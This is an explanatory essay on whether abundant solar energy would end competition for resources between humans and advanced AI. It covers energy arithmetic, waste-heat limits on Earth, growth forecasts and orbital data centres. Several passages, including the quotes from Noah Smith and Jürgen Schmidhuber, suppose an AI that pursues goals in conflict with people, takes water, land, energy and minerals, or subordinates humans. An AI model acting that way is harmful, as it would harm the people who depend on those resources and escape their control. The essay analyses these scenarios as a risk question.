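# Would abundant energy end competition for resources between humans and advanced AI?

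## The argument from abundant energy, and the quantities behind it

The argument from abundant energy holds that the Sun gives out so much energy that advanced AI would have no need to take anything from people. "Advanced AI" here means systems that match or exceed people at nearly all work, including building and running machines. The argument answers the worry that such systems could compete with people even without malice, because almost any large project takes electricity, metals and land, and people depend on the same things. The economist Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, raised this worry in a post excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*. A superintelligent AI could use all the water, energy, land and minerals in the world, Smith wrote, "so why would it let humanity have any for ourselves?"

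Supporters of the argument answer that the energy available on Earth is a tiny part of the total supply. Human energy use equals about one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output. Nearly all of that output misses Earth and goes into space, where machines could perhaps operate more easily than people can live.

### Energy, power and the size of the Sun

Heating, moving or computing something takes energy, which physicists measure in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and its unit, the watt, is one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on an electricity bill, is the energy that 1,000 watts delivers in an hour.

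These units reflect the difference between a stock and a flow. A coal seam is a stock because it holds a limited number of joules, which its owners can burn over ten years or a thousand. Sunlight is a flow. A limited number of joules arrives each second, so nobody can use tomorrow's sunlight today, and whatever plants or panels don't catch is lost.

People easily confuse gigawatts with gigawatt-hours, and the error can be large. *Solar power, from futurist speculation to business plan* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a calculation that Elon Musk posted in 2024. One square mile of ground receives about 2.5 gigawatts of sunlight. Musk assumed that panels would cover 80 percent of the ground, convert 25 percent of the sunlight that hit them, and have about six usable hours a day, and got 3 gigawatt-hours of electricity per day. That averages 125 megawatts over 24 hours,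 a twentieth of the original 2.5 gigawatts.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) put world energy consumption in 2025 at 655 exajoules (one exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). Over the year's roughly 31.6 million seconds, that is an average power of 20.8 terawatts, or 20.8 trillion watts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives a lower total of a little over 600 exajoules, or 19 terawatts or slightly more. The difference probably comes from what each body counts, and it is negligible compared with the Sun's output.

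At Earth's distance, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1.36 kilowatts of sunlight, a figure called the solar constant. Earth blocks as much light as a flat disc of the same radius, 6,371 km. The disc's area is 1.275 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts reach the top of the atmosphere, and less reaches the ground.

Google's proposal for orbiting data centres, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), gives the Sun's total output as 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of this. Sunlight reaching Earth has spread over a sphere with a radius of 150 million km, or about 23,500 Earth radii, and Earth's disc covers 1/(4 × 23,500²) of that sphere's surface.

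| Flow | Power in watts | Compared with world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| One human body | 100 | one 200-billionth |
| Eight billion human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ (800 gigawatts) | 4 percent |
| World electricity use, 2025 | 3.3 × 10¹² | 16 percent |
| World energy use, 2025 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 8,300 times |
| The Sun's total output | 3.86 × 10²⁶ | about 19 trillion times |

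The figure for one body, 97 watts, includes only the energy in the food a person eats, at 2,000 kilocalories a day. It greatly understates what a person needs, because growing food takes land, water and sunlight.

The table contains two very large jumps. Earth receives about 8,300 times as much energy from the Sun as people use, but any machine that draws on this surplus does so on the planet where people live. The Sun's total output is 2.2 billion times larger than Earth's share, and all of that additional energy is away from Earth. Supporters of the argument are referring to this energy away from Earth when they speak of a billion times more energy.

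### What "abundant" can mean

A resource is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others. Fields and kilowatt-hours are rival, but the proof of a theorem is not, since any number of people can use it at once. A resource remains rival even when the total is huge. Light that lands on a solar panel never reaches the wheat underneath, however much more light there is elsewhere in space. But a huge total can make the rivalry harmless, provided that each party has access to a share.

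Because of that proviso, it helps to separate three meanings of abundant energy: the physical supply is large, the price is low, or everyone who needs energy can get it. Getting it to everyone takes wires, money and somebody's permission as well as supply.

In 2026, the world's total energy supply was growing, yet some people paid more for energy and others had to use less. Solar power had just become the largest contributor to growth in the world's energy supply for the first time, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). The agency's mid-year update, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*, forecast that electricity demand would rise by 3.6 percent over the year, after 3 percent in 2025. But disruption to shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz had driven gas prices in Asia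 and Europe to their highest since the energy crisis of 2022–23, and authorities in some regions took emergency measures to curb energy use.

Below, "energy abundance" is used only in the physical sense, to mean that usable energy far exceeds what people need. Energy could be abundant in this sense and still be expensive or unavailable to some households. The figures in the table cover only physical supply.

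### The Kardashev scale

Writers on this subject often use the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they command the energy of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published it in 1964 for a narrower purpose. According to New Space Economy, he was studying how far a radio signal could travel, how much information it could carry, and how strong it would have to be for distant astronomers to detect it.

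Kardashev set Type I at about 4 × 10¹² watts, close to what humanity was using at the time. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) likewise describes Type I as the energy available to humanity in 1964. By that definition, people passed Type I long ago and now use about five times as much. Most writers now use a later definition, in which Type I is planet-sized.

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought the gaps between the types were too wide and, as Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) describes, turned the scale into a formula with finer gradations. Its usual form is K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10, where P is power in watts. For today's 2.08 × 10¹³ watts the logarithm is 13.3, so K is 0.73. The Sun's full output gives 2.06. Because the scale is logarithmic, 0.73 is much further from 2 than it looks. Each tenth of a step multiplies power by ten, so a whole step multiplies it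 by ten billion.

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson published the best-known proposal for reaching Type II. Discover's *Our Next Billion Years* describes it as a plan to rearrange Jupiter into a shell around the Sun. Most engineers who discuss the idea now picture a Dyson swarm instead, a vast set of separate orbiting collectors that together capture much or all of the star's light. Dyson also remarked that the sunlight on less than 0.5 percent of the Sahara would cover the world's energy needs. That figure looks low for today, though the share needed is still small. If a square metre of desert receives about 270 watts averaged over day and night, supplying 20.8 terawatts would take over 0.8 percent of the Sahara even with perfect conversion, and about 4 percent with panels that convert a fifth of the light.

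The scale has moved from astronomy into arguments about technology. Musk wrote in 2024 that anyone who understands it will see that nearly all energy generation must end up solar. *Physical AI* (2026), a paper on AI that acts in the material world, treats Type II as a stage of development. One reason it gives for heading there is that new computing, energy and manufacturing sites on Earth take up space and can bring their builders into conflict with local communities and other industries. K depends only on the total energy, so a civilisation's score could be the same whether people held all of that energy or none of it.

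### Who makes the argument

The idea that machines would do well to leave Earth predates the current interest in AI. In an early version that Elon University reproduces, a writer named Platt warned that robots built to serve people with maximum efficiency could become a hazard, since they would look for energy and raw materials wherever they were cheapest and least regulated. Platt thought "the ideal way" to do this was to move some operations off Earth. Robots do not breathe, weightlessness does not disorient them, and the asteroid belt has minerals and no rules about noise or pollution. The 2016 paper *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* argues that space chiefly offers "real estate that biology does not need".

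The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has made this argument the longest and most confidently. His laboratory developed long short-term memory, a kind of neural network that phone makers later used for speech recognition. He laid out the argument in full in an interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He expects some AIs to be smarter than people within a few decades. At first, he predicts, they will be very interested in humans because they will be curious about life and their own origins. In the long run, he thinks they will care much more about one another and will spread to wherever the resources are. "There's a billion times more sunlight in space than here," he said, so he expects them to emigrate and have little to do with people. His figure is consistent with the table and is, if anything, slightly low.

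Schmidhuber has made much the same prediction in many talks. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports that he told a United Nations summit that year that AIs would realise what people realised long ago, that most resources lie outside the "thin film of biosphere". In a 2016 talk covered by Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 and the colonisation of the galaxy a few million years after that. (Futurism's headline wrongly dates the colonisation of the galaxy to the 2050s.) In a 2024 talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that AIs that set their own goals will want to build more and bigger AIs, so they will go where almost all the matter and energy for doing so is. He expects this emigration only in the long run. In the same talk, he called the near-term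 future human-centred and observed that no robot could yet come to a house and fix its wiring.

He also told The Hindu that people should fear those who share their goals and have to fight over them, which is why man's worst enemy is man. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he suggested that future AIs would be mostly interested in other AIs, as politicians are in other politicians and frogs in other frogs, and pointed out that people have not set out to kill all the ants. His arguments from abundant sunlight and from AI's indifference to humans support each other. By his own test, an AI and a town that both need power share a goal, and they need an ample supply somewhere else to avoid fighting over it.

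Some of Schmidhuber's other statements are less reassuring. He told The Hindu that AIs would have no desire to exterminate people, but granted in the same answer that people have accidentally wiped out many species, including some they never knew existed. In an email interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicts that users will give AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones, and that the laws of physics and the availability of physical resources will then determine which AIs multiply and become dominant. That would be harsh competition for resources, although it could take place among AIs far from Earth. He explained his calm to Deutsche Telekom, in *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, by saying that people will no longer be the summit of creation and should be delighted to have helped the universe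 to its next step. That reason for calm doesn't depend on things going well for people.

Unlike Schmidhuber, who makes a forecast, Smith makes a proposal. *My thoughts on AI safety* (15 December 2025) explains why he is not very afraid that a superintelligence would destroy humanity, and what might lower the risk further. One of his answers is that an AI able to rewrite its own wants could simply make itself content. He would also accelerate the development of outer space to reduce "actual, real competition over scarce resources" between humans and AIs, as Marginal Revolution quotes him. Space is much less hostile to robots and computers than to humans, and Musk and Jeff Bezos are already trying to put data centres there.

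Smith's claim is more careful than Schmidhuber's. He thinks people could make it easier for AIs to leave, but he does not predict that they will leave of their own accord, and he speaks of minimising competition rather than ending it. Such a policy would also push in a direction that some companies favour for their own reasons. The Google proposal concludes from the growth in demand for computing that the best way to power AI will probably, at some point, be to tap the Sun more directly. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Musk has said that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he remains concerned about AI safety.

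Most of these writers picture Earth for people and space for machines. Ugo Bardi makes a similar suggestion in *The Limits to AIs*, that the two might occupy separate niches, as trees and grasses do. But people may want to use space too. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) also estimates that there is a billion times more solar energy in space than on Earth, but it assigns that energy to humans, most of whom would live in billions of orbiting habitats.

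### Competition and subordination

Resource competition occurs when one party's use of a resource leaves another with less than it wants or needs, whether or not they are hostile. Two farms that draw on the same stream compete in a dry summer even if the farmers are friends, and a second stream would end the competition.

Subordination is a lasting condition in which one party's situation depends on decisions by another that it cannot contest or escape. Smith himself illustrated it two months after his post on AI safety, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026). His pet rabbit had bitten his finger by accident, and he reflects that a tiger would have killed him. People mostly keep pets smaller and weaker than themselves, so that they can train and restrain them. With AI, he writes, humans will no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet, and will be "sleeping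 next to a tiger" for the rest of their lives. The comparison does not depend on scarcity, because even when a rabbit has all the hay it can eat, its owner decides where it lives and whether it sees a vet.

Either condition can occur without the other. Two countries of equal strength can compete for a gas field without either ruling the other, and a town can receive unlimited free electricity through a single switch that it does not control. More energy would help the countries but not the town, which already has all it wants.

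### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The supply of energy can exceed all needs, those of people and those of AI together.
2. AI can reach that supply soon enough.
3. AI can meet its demand without taking what people use.
4. Without competition for energy, people are safe and free.

These premises imply that advanced AI poses no threat to people's livelihood or liberty. Schmidhuber and Smith each state only part of this argument, so the list is a reconstruction meant to give the conclusion its best support.

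The argument needs all four. If supply could never exceed needs, perhaps because an AI's demand grows with whatever it can get, competition would just continue on a larger scale. If the supply is ample but takes a century to reach, while AI's demand on Earth doubles every few years, people and machines would compete throughout that century. "Soon enough" therefore has to mean before that competition does serious harm. The 2016 paper on space industry hints at this difficulty when it says that Earth would be an easier and cheaper place to start building self-replicating factories.

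Even with ample energy within reach, AI might take what people use. It might collect sunlight in space and want the sunlight on Earth as well, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, bases his rebuttal on this possibility. Ending competition for energy would also not be enough to guarantee that people are safe and free. They could still compete with AI for water, land and minerals, the other resources in Smith's question, and AI could subordinate them even if nothing were scarce.

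The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. But if a premise is false, it doesn't follow that people are in danger. They might be safe for a reason that has little to do with how much energy the Sun provides, such as the indifference Schmidhuber expects or the contentment Smith hopes for.

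## How far energy use on Earth can grow

A fusion plant that cost nothing to build and ran on seawater would remove the risk of running out of fuel, but waste heat would still limit how much energy people and machines could use on Earth. Almost all the energy anyone uses ends up as heat. Friction turns a motor's work into heat, walls warm as they absorb lamplight, and a computer chip turns practically all its electricity directly into heat. Space has no air or water to carry this heat away, so Earth can shed it only by radiation, and a planet radiates more only when it gets hotter. The waste-heat limit is the level of energy use at which the heat released warms the planet beyond what its inhabitants can bear.

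In 1969, the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko warned that, at the growth rates of the time, the heat from human energy use would be comparable to the energy coming from the Sun in less than 200 years. Balbi and Lingam (2024) quote this warning in *Waste Heat and Habitability* and work out what it would mean for an Earth-like planet.

### How a planet sheds heat

Under the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of a warm surface radiates σT⁴ watts. T is the surface's temperature in kelvins, which are degrees Celsius above absolute zero (−273 °C), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸.

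Sunlight lands on a disc, while heat leaves from a whole sphere with four times the disc's area. The solar constant of 1,360 watts therefore averages out at 340 watts for each square metre of Earth's surface. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30 percent of that, a share known as the albedo, and Earth absorbs the remaining 238 watts. Its temperature settles where the outgoing heat equals the incoming:

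σT⁴ = 238, which gives T = 255 K, or −18 °C.

The surface is much warmer, averaging 288 K (15 °C). Greenhouse gases absorb infrared radiation from the ground, so most of the heat that escapes to space leaves from higher, colder air.

Now suppose that power stations add q watts per square metre from a source such as fusion or coal. Earth has to warm by some amount ΔT until it radiates the extra heat as well:

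σ(T + ΔT)⁴ = 238 + q

ΔT = T × [(1 + q/238)^¼ − 1]

For small q this is close to (T/4) × (q/238), so 1 percent more heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1 percent. Balbi and Lingam derive the same relation and compare it with an earlier climate simulation of the continental United States and western Europe in 2100. For waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre, the formula gives 0.36 K of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 K in the simulation. The formula is accurate enough for rough estimates, but it underestimates the warming.

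The direct heating from energy use is tiny today. World energy use of 20.8 terawatts, spread over the planet's 510 million square kilometres, comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. According to Balbi and Lingam, the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap 2.7 watts per square metre, more than 60 times as much.

### When heat becomes a problem

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Added heat equal to 1 percent of that would be 1,200 terawatts, around 60 times present energy use. The formula gives a warming of 0.6 K from the radiating temperature of 255 K, or 0.7 K at the surface if the temperature there rises by the same fraction.

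That leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a little under 4 watts per square metre and, on the usual central estimate, eventually warms the planet by about 3 K. At the same ratio, the 2.4 watts per square metre in this example would warm it by nearly 2 K. This would add to the warming from greenhouse gases, and switching to a carbon-free fuel would not prevent it.

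How soon this happens depends on how fast demand grows. Demand that grows at a constant rate r multiplies by 60 in ln(60) ÷ r years, where ln(60) is about 4.1. That takes about 27 years at 15 percent a year and about 205 years at 2 percent.

Warming would threaten life long before the oceans boiled. Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds for this. The first is a rapid warming of about 6 K, which might collapse global biodiversity, according to ecological simulations they cite. The second is a surface temperature of around 330 K (57 °C), at which so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could lose much of its water to space. The table applies their formula to both thresholds and to the boiling point, starting from today's energy use and a surface temperature of 288 K.

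| Condition, before feedbacks | Added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 15% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 K warmer | 1% | 60 | 27 | 205 |
| 6 K warmer | 9% | 500 | 41 | 311 |
| Surface at 330 K | 72% | 4,200 | 56 | 417 |
| Surface at 373 K (boiling) | 181% | 10,600 | 62 | 463 |

Feedbacks would bring the dates forward. If they tripled the warming, it would reach 6 K about seven and a half years earlier with energy use growing 15 percent a year.

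### Why solar panels on the ground add less heat

A solar panel in a field captures sunlight that would otherwise have reached the ground, where the soil would have turned most of it into heat. Some of the captured energy travels as electricity to a house or data centre and becomes heat there instead. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) concludes that solar and wind power are safe in this respect because they only redirect existing energy flows, whereas fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat.

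Solar panels can add heat to the Earth because they are dark and absorb light that pale ground would have reflected into space. Suppose 100 joules of sunlight fall on desert that reflects 30 of them and absorbs 70. A panel on the same spot might reflect 5 and absorb 95, turning 20 into electricity. All 95 joules end up as heat somewhere, 25 more than before, so each joule of electricity comes with 1.25 joules of extra heat. The panel would add very little over forest or open sea, because they are already dark. A fusion plant that converted a third of its heat into electricity would release 3 joules of heat for every joule delivered.

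Balbi and Lingam reach a lower figure for solar, at most 0.3 joules of extra heat per joule of useful energy, by assuming black panels that convert everything they absorb, so they describe it as a lower bound. This lower figure would not apply to power beamed down from collectors in space, which would bring in energy that would otherwise have missed Earth.

Ground solar is also limited by the amount of sunlight that reaches the ground. In *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, the bioinformatics scientist Sam Clamons estimates that the world's solar panels now absorb about 1,200 gigawatts of sunlight and turn about 240 gigawatts into electricity. If they kept spreading at their current exponential rate, by about 2070 they would absorb more light than the whole planet receives. Clamons infers from this that growth will probably level off this century. The area needed would become a problem earlier.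 At the Sahara yields used above, generating 1.2 petawatts of solar electricity would take about 22 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of the Sahara.

### Exponential growth against a fixed supply

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) is the most sweeping recent attempt to estimate when energy use will reach these ceilings. Robert Nachtrieb is at the MIT Sloan business school. Steven J. Smith (not the economist Noah Smith, who makes a separate argument about space) works at Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company. Nachtrieb and Smith call collecting solar energy in space "the obvious next step" if AI-driven demand keeps growing, and Blue Origin would stand to gain from that. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so the affiliation is mainly a reason to examine the assumptions closely.

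All of their dates come from one formula:

t = k/r

Here t is the number of years until demand reaches a limit, r is the yearly growth rate, and k measures how far away the limit is. For a flow such as sunlight, k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present demand. Nachtrieb and Smith start from world energy use of 633 exajoules a year. The sunlight reaching Earth is about 8,650 times that, so k is ln(8,650), or about 9.1. If demand grew 15 percent a year, it would equal all of Earth's sunlight in 9.1 ÷ 0.15, or about 61 years.

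For fuel in the ground or the sea, the calculation is slightly different because it depends on the total burned so far. If D is present yearly demand and R is the stock, then k = ln(rR/D + 1). The largest stock by far is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn. Seawater holds about 33 grams of it per cubic metre. Nachtrieb and Smith multiply this by the volume of the oceans and the energy that complete fusion would release per gram, and get 15.8 trillion exajoules. That is more than 20 million times the energy in all the coal, oil, natural gas and uranium resources they count.

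At today's rate of use, this deuterium would last 25 billion years, about five times the Sun's remaining lifetime. It would last 1,930 years if use grew by 1 percent a year, and 147 years if use grew by 15 percent a year.

| Limit | k | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 303 | 61 |
| Earth's surface at boiling point | 10.0 | 1,000 | 333 | 67 |
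| All deuterium in the oceans | 19.3 to 22.0 | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |

The coefficient for deuterium varies because r appears inside the logarithm. Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate when a civilisation spreading between the stars could no longer reach new stars fast enough to sustain its growth, even at the speed of light. At 15 percent growth, it would reach that limit only 33 years after it began using the Sun's whole output.

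The Sun's total output is about 19 trillion times what people use, but demand would match it after about 44 doublings. If demand grew continuously at 15 percent a year, it would double every 4.6 years and reach that limit in about two centuries. A supply large enough to meet constant demand can therefore still run short if demand keeps growing. This calculation doesn't establish whether AI's demand would keep doubling.

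### How well the dates hold up

Nachtrieb and Smith's formula applies the 15 percent growth rate of data centres to all energy use, so the 67-year figure for boiling depends on energy use by cars, steelworks and kitchen stoves growing as fast as AI's. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours, or 1.7 exajoules, in 2025, according to the IEA. If the calculation starts from that instead of 633 exajoules, demand has to grow by a further factor of about 360, which takes some 39 more years at 15 percent. Boiling is then about 106 years away.

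A nearer-term forecast in the paper is also too early. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share of the world's electricity use at 1.5 percent in 2024, though the capacity chart behind their growth rate covers all data centres. They expect AI to match all other electricity use by about 2050, but if AI's use grows by 15 percent a year and the rest by 2 or 3 percent, that would happen in the late 2050s. Data centres would not match all other energy use, including fuel for transport and heating, until about 2070.

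The paper's baseline is the whole world's energy use, including construction. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post named after the paper's term for the boiling threshold, mistakes this baseline for the demand of data centres alone, and warns that the extra energy needed to build them would shorten the 67 years. The post is right, though, that 67 years overstates the time available, because Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached boiling point.

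The boiling coefficient of 10.0 is a little high. It appears to come from heating Earth from 255 K, its radiating temperature, to 373 K, but the surface starts at 288 K. With 288 K, the same formula gives a coefficient of about 9.3, which shortens the time to boiling at 15 percent growth from 67 years to 62. This change is much smaller than the 39 years from the choice of baseline, and in the opposite direction.

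A more serious problem with the deuterium dates is that nobody could burn the fuel that fast on Earth. To use it up in 147 years, demand in the final year would have to reach 2.4 trillion exajoules, over 400,000 times the energy Earth receives from sunlight in a year. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a planet releasing that much heat would be at about 7,100 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun. Even at 1 percent growth, the planet would be at about 3,600 K when the last of the deuterium burned. In the paper's simulation, fusion nonetheless supplies the growth in demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200, about a century after the surface would be boiling according to the paper's own formula.

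Waste heat would limit fusion on Earth well before the fuel ran out. At a constant 1.2 petawatts, the oceans' deuterium would last around 400 million years.

All these temperatures are where Earth would eventually settle, but the oceans would slow the warming. Heating all the world's seawater by 1°C takes roughly 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules. At 15 percent growth, the waste heat released by the formula's date for boiling would warm a fully mixed ocean by only about 8°C. The upper waters would warm first, so the surface would heat up faster than that average suggests, but boiling would still come some years after the formula's date.

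Energy use may not be growing exponentially. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, fitted curves to world energy figures for 1965 to 2024. The best exponential grew by 2.01 percent a year, but a straight line rising by 0.244 terawatts a year fitted statistically just as well. Added heat would reach 1 percent of absorbed sunlight in about two centuries on the exponential and in some 4,800 years on the straight line. Gurovich points out that any exponential will eventually cross any threshold, so the crossing date reflects the assumed growth rate and is not really a prediction.

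Assumptions about steady growth can be far off. Budyko's 1969 warning that heat from human energy use could rival sunlight within 200 years depended on energy use growing by about 5 percent a year. At that rate, the world would now be using around 100 terawatts instead of 21.

But past data cannot rule out faster growth either, and Gurovich acknowledges that a technological transition could change the pattern. Once machines can build more machines without human labour, 15 percent might be slow. *How fast is post AGI growth*, a podcast episode from the research group Forethought, presents an estimate that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year. If energy use doubled with it, waste heat would reach 1 percent of absorbed sunlight in about six years.

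Physics also puts some limit on that pace. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* points out that an economy running on solar panels cannot grow faster than its panels repay the energy used to make them. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, puts the payback time of thin-film panels in very sunny places at about two-thirds of a year. Panels that put all their output into making more panels would then take at least five and a half months to double. Shulman expects better technology to shorten this to about a month.

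| Assumption about growth | Years until added heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|
| All energy use doubles every year | 6 |
| All energy use grows 15% a year | 27 |
| Data centres alone grow 15% a year | 67 |
| All energy use grows 2% a year | 205 |
| All energy use rises in a straight line, as in Gurovich's fit | 4,800 |

These dates assume that the energy comes from fuel or fusion, and they would be later with ground-based solar. The physics of the waste-heat limit is about as well established as anything in this debate, but the estimated time until energy use reaches that limit varies by a factor of 800 depending on the assumption about growth.

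### What could slow the growth

Nachtrieb and Smith list several forces that might slow AI before it reaches any of these limits. They say energy is the main running cost of AI, so when supply falls behind demand and electricity prices rise, AI services become less profitable and companies build fewer data centres. This is probably the most dependable of the forces, since it needs no treaty or foresight, but households also have to pay the higher prices.

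The effect of efficiency is harder to judge. Suppose engineers could do the same computing with a tenth of the energy. Energy demand would fall by 90 percent and, at 15 percent annual growth, return to its original level in ln(10) ÷ 0.15 ≈ 15 years. At 2 percent growth, the return would take 115 years. A one-off gain therefore helps least where growth is fastest. Gains that continue every year help more because they lower the growth rate itself. But the 15 percent figure comes from the actual growth of data centres, so it already includes recent efficiency gains. Efficiency would have to improve faster than it has recently to slow that growth.

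AI could also save energy elsewhere. Zhu and Zhu express the world's total heat release as today's level, minus the waste that AI eliminates, plus the heat from AI itself. For example, they estimate that planning routes for the more than 40,000 large ships at sea would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. A tonne of fuel oil holds about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, so if the estimate is right, the saving would be thousands of times the energy used. But they offer no measurements to support it. Such savings are also limited, because AI cannot eliminate more than all of today's 21 terawatts, which is less than 2 percent of the 1.2 petawatts in the worked example. Zhu and Zhu also expect people and machines to use much of the saved energy for further growth.

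Two other brakes on the list look weaker. One is a shift from training models to running them, which takes far less energy per use. But the number of uses can grow without any obvious limit, and AI agents that work around the clock use a great deal of energy. The other is a shortage of human-written text for training, expected by 2032 according to one forecast that Nachtrieb and Smith cite. But developers already train models partly by having them practise on tasks, which depends more on computing power than on text.

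### Sharing a limited heat budget

If humans were the only energy users, everyone could have abundant energy without overheating Earth. The limit of 1.2 petawatts would allow each of eight billion people 150 kilowatts, compared with an average of 2.6 today and roughly 10 in the United States.

The planet's capacity to shed heat is a rival resource. If data centres release a petawatt of heat, everyone else can release a petawatt less before the planet reaches the same temperature, however much fuel is left. Cheap fusion would make this worse by removing the cost that now keeps energy use down. No one owns this capacity, so no one can limit its use by refusing to sell it, as the owner of a field or a supply of electricity could.

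In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman sees heat as one of the limits an automated economy would run into on Earth. He takes 5 or 10 percent of incoming sunlight as close to the most Earth could sustain, enough for about a million watts per person. That looks optimistic, because if the energy came from fusion, even 5 percent would warm the surface by about 5 K before feedbacks. That much energy use would be tolerable only if most of the energy came from sunlight that dark surfaces already absorb, or if someone deliberately cooled the planet.

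Shulman compares heat to carbon emissions because every country contributes to the problem and none can solve it alone. He suggests that governments might end up with heat-emission quotas, perhaps in proportion to population, past economic output, or a mixture of the two. Quotas by population would give people a claim on the heat budget even if their labour were no longer worth anything, while quotas by economic output would favour whoever owned the machines. Shulman also stresses how much income and military power a country could gain by allowing construction that others forbid. Governments would have the same incentive to exceed a heat quota.

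Engineers could raise the limit on energy use by reflecting more sunlight back into space. Clamons calculates that reflecting an extra 0.2 percent of incoming sunlight would roughly cancel the planet's present energy imbalance. Offsetting 1.2 petawatts of waste heat would take about 0.7 percent, and offsetting ten times as much would take 7 percent. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air and sunshades in orbit as possible methods, and note that such projects have drawn engineering, political and ethical objections. Reflecting sunlight would also leave less light for crops and solar panels.

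Balbi and Lingam see three broad outcomes for a technological species whose energy use is growing: it overheats its planet and dies out, it stops increasing its energy use, or it moves the heaviest users of energy off the planet. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) names AI data centres as candidates for the move. A computer in orbit can radiate its heat into space, and almost none of it reaches Earth.

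## What it takes to collect the Sun's energy in space

An orbital data centre is a group of satellites that carry computers, power them with sunlight and send the results down to Earth. Nobody has built a large one, but SpaceX, Google, Blue Origin and several smaller companies plan to. Their plans are the best evidence so far of how quickly AI's energy use could move off the planet.

The worked example below is a data centre that draws 1 gigawatt. SpaceX's two sites near Memphis supply about that much to their computers today, according to the company's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock-market listing.

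### Panels and radiators

Above the atmosphere, solar panels that convert 25 percent of sunlight into electricity produce 340 watts per square metre, so generating 1 gigawatt takes 2.9 square kilometres of panels. Generating as much in the Sahara would take about 15 square kilometres of the same panels, and a data centre there would need batteries to run through the night.

How much sunlight a satellite gets depends on its orbit. A satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit passes near the poles and follows the boundary between day and night, so it is almost always in sunlight. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed in March with the US communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), includes a sample layout for 998,240 satellites. About half would have near-polar orbits suited to constant sunlight. The rest would have orbits tilted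 about 30 degrees from the equator and could spend up to a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow.

The satellite then has to get rid of the heat from its chips. It can only radiate this heat, because the vacuum around it insulates it like the vacuum in the wall of a thermos flask. A data centre on the ground can get rid of 1 gigawatt by evaporating about 420 kilograms of water a second. Satellites need no water for cooling, but the cold of space does little to help them, contrary to a common claim. Marcia Smith (2026), for example, writes in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that they need no water "since space itself is so cold".

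By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, an ideal surface at 330 K (57 °C) radiates 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 330⁴ = 672 watts per square metre. A flat radiator has two faces, so each square metre sheds 1,345 watts, and shedding 1 gigawatt of heat takes 0.74 square kilometres. Real coatings radiate perhaps 90 percent as well as an ideal surface, which raises the area to 0.83 square kilometres. Infrared radiation and reflected sunlight from Earth also warm the radiator. If each face absorbed 100 watts per square metre, the area would reach about 1 square kilometre. Even if deep space were at 150 K instead of 3 K, the radiator would lose only 4 percent of its cooling power.

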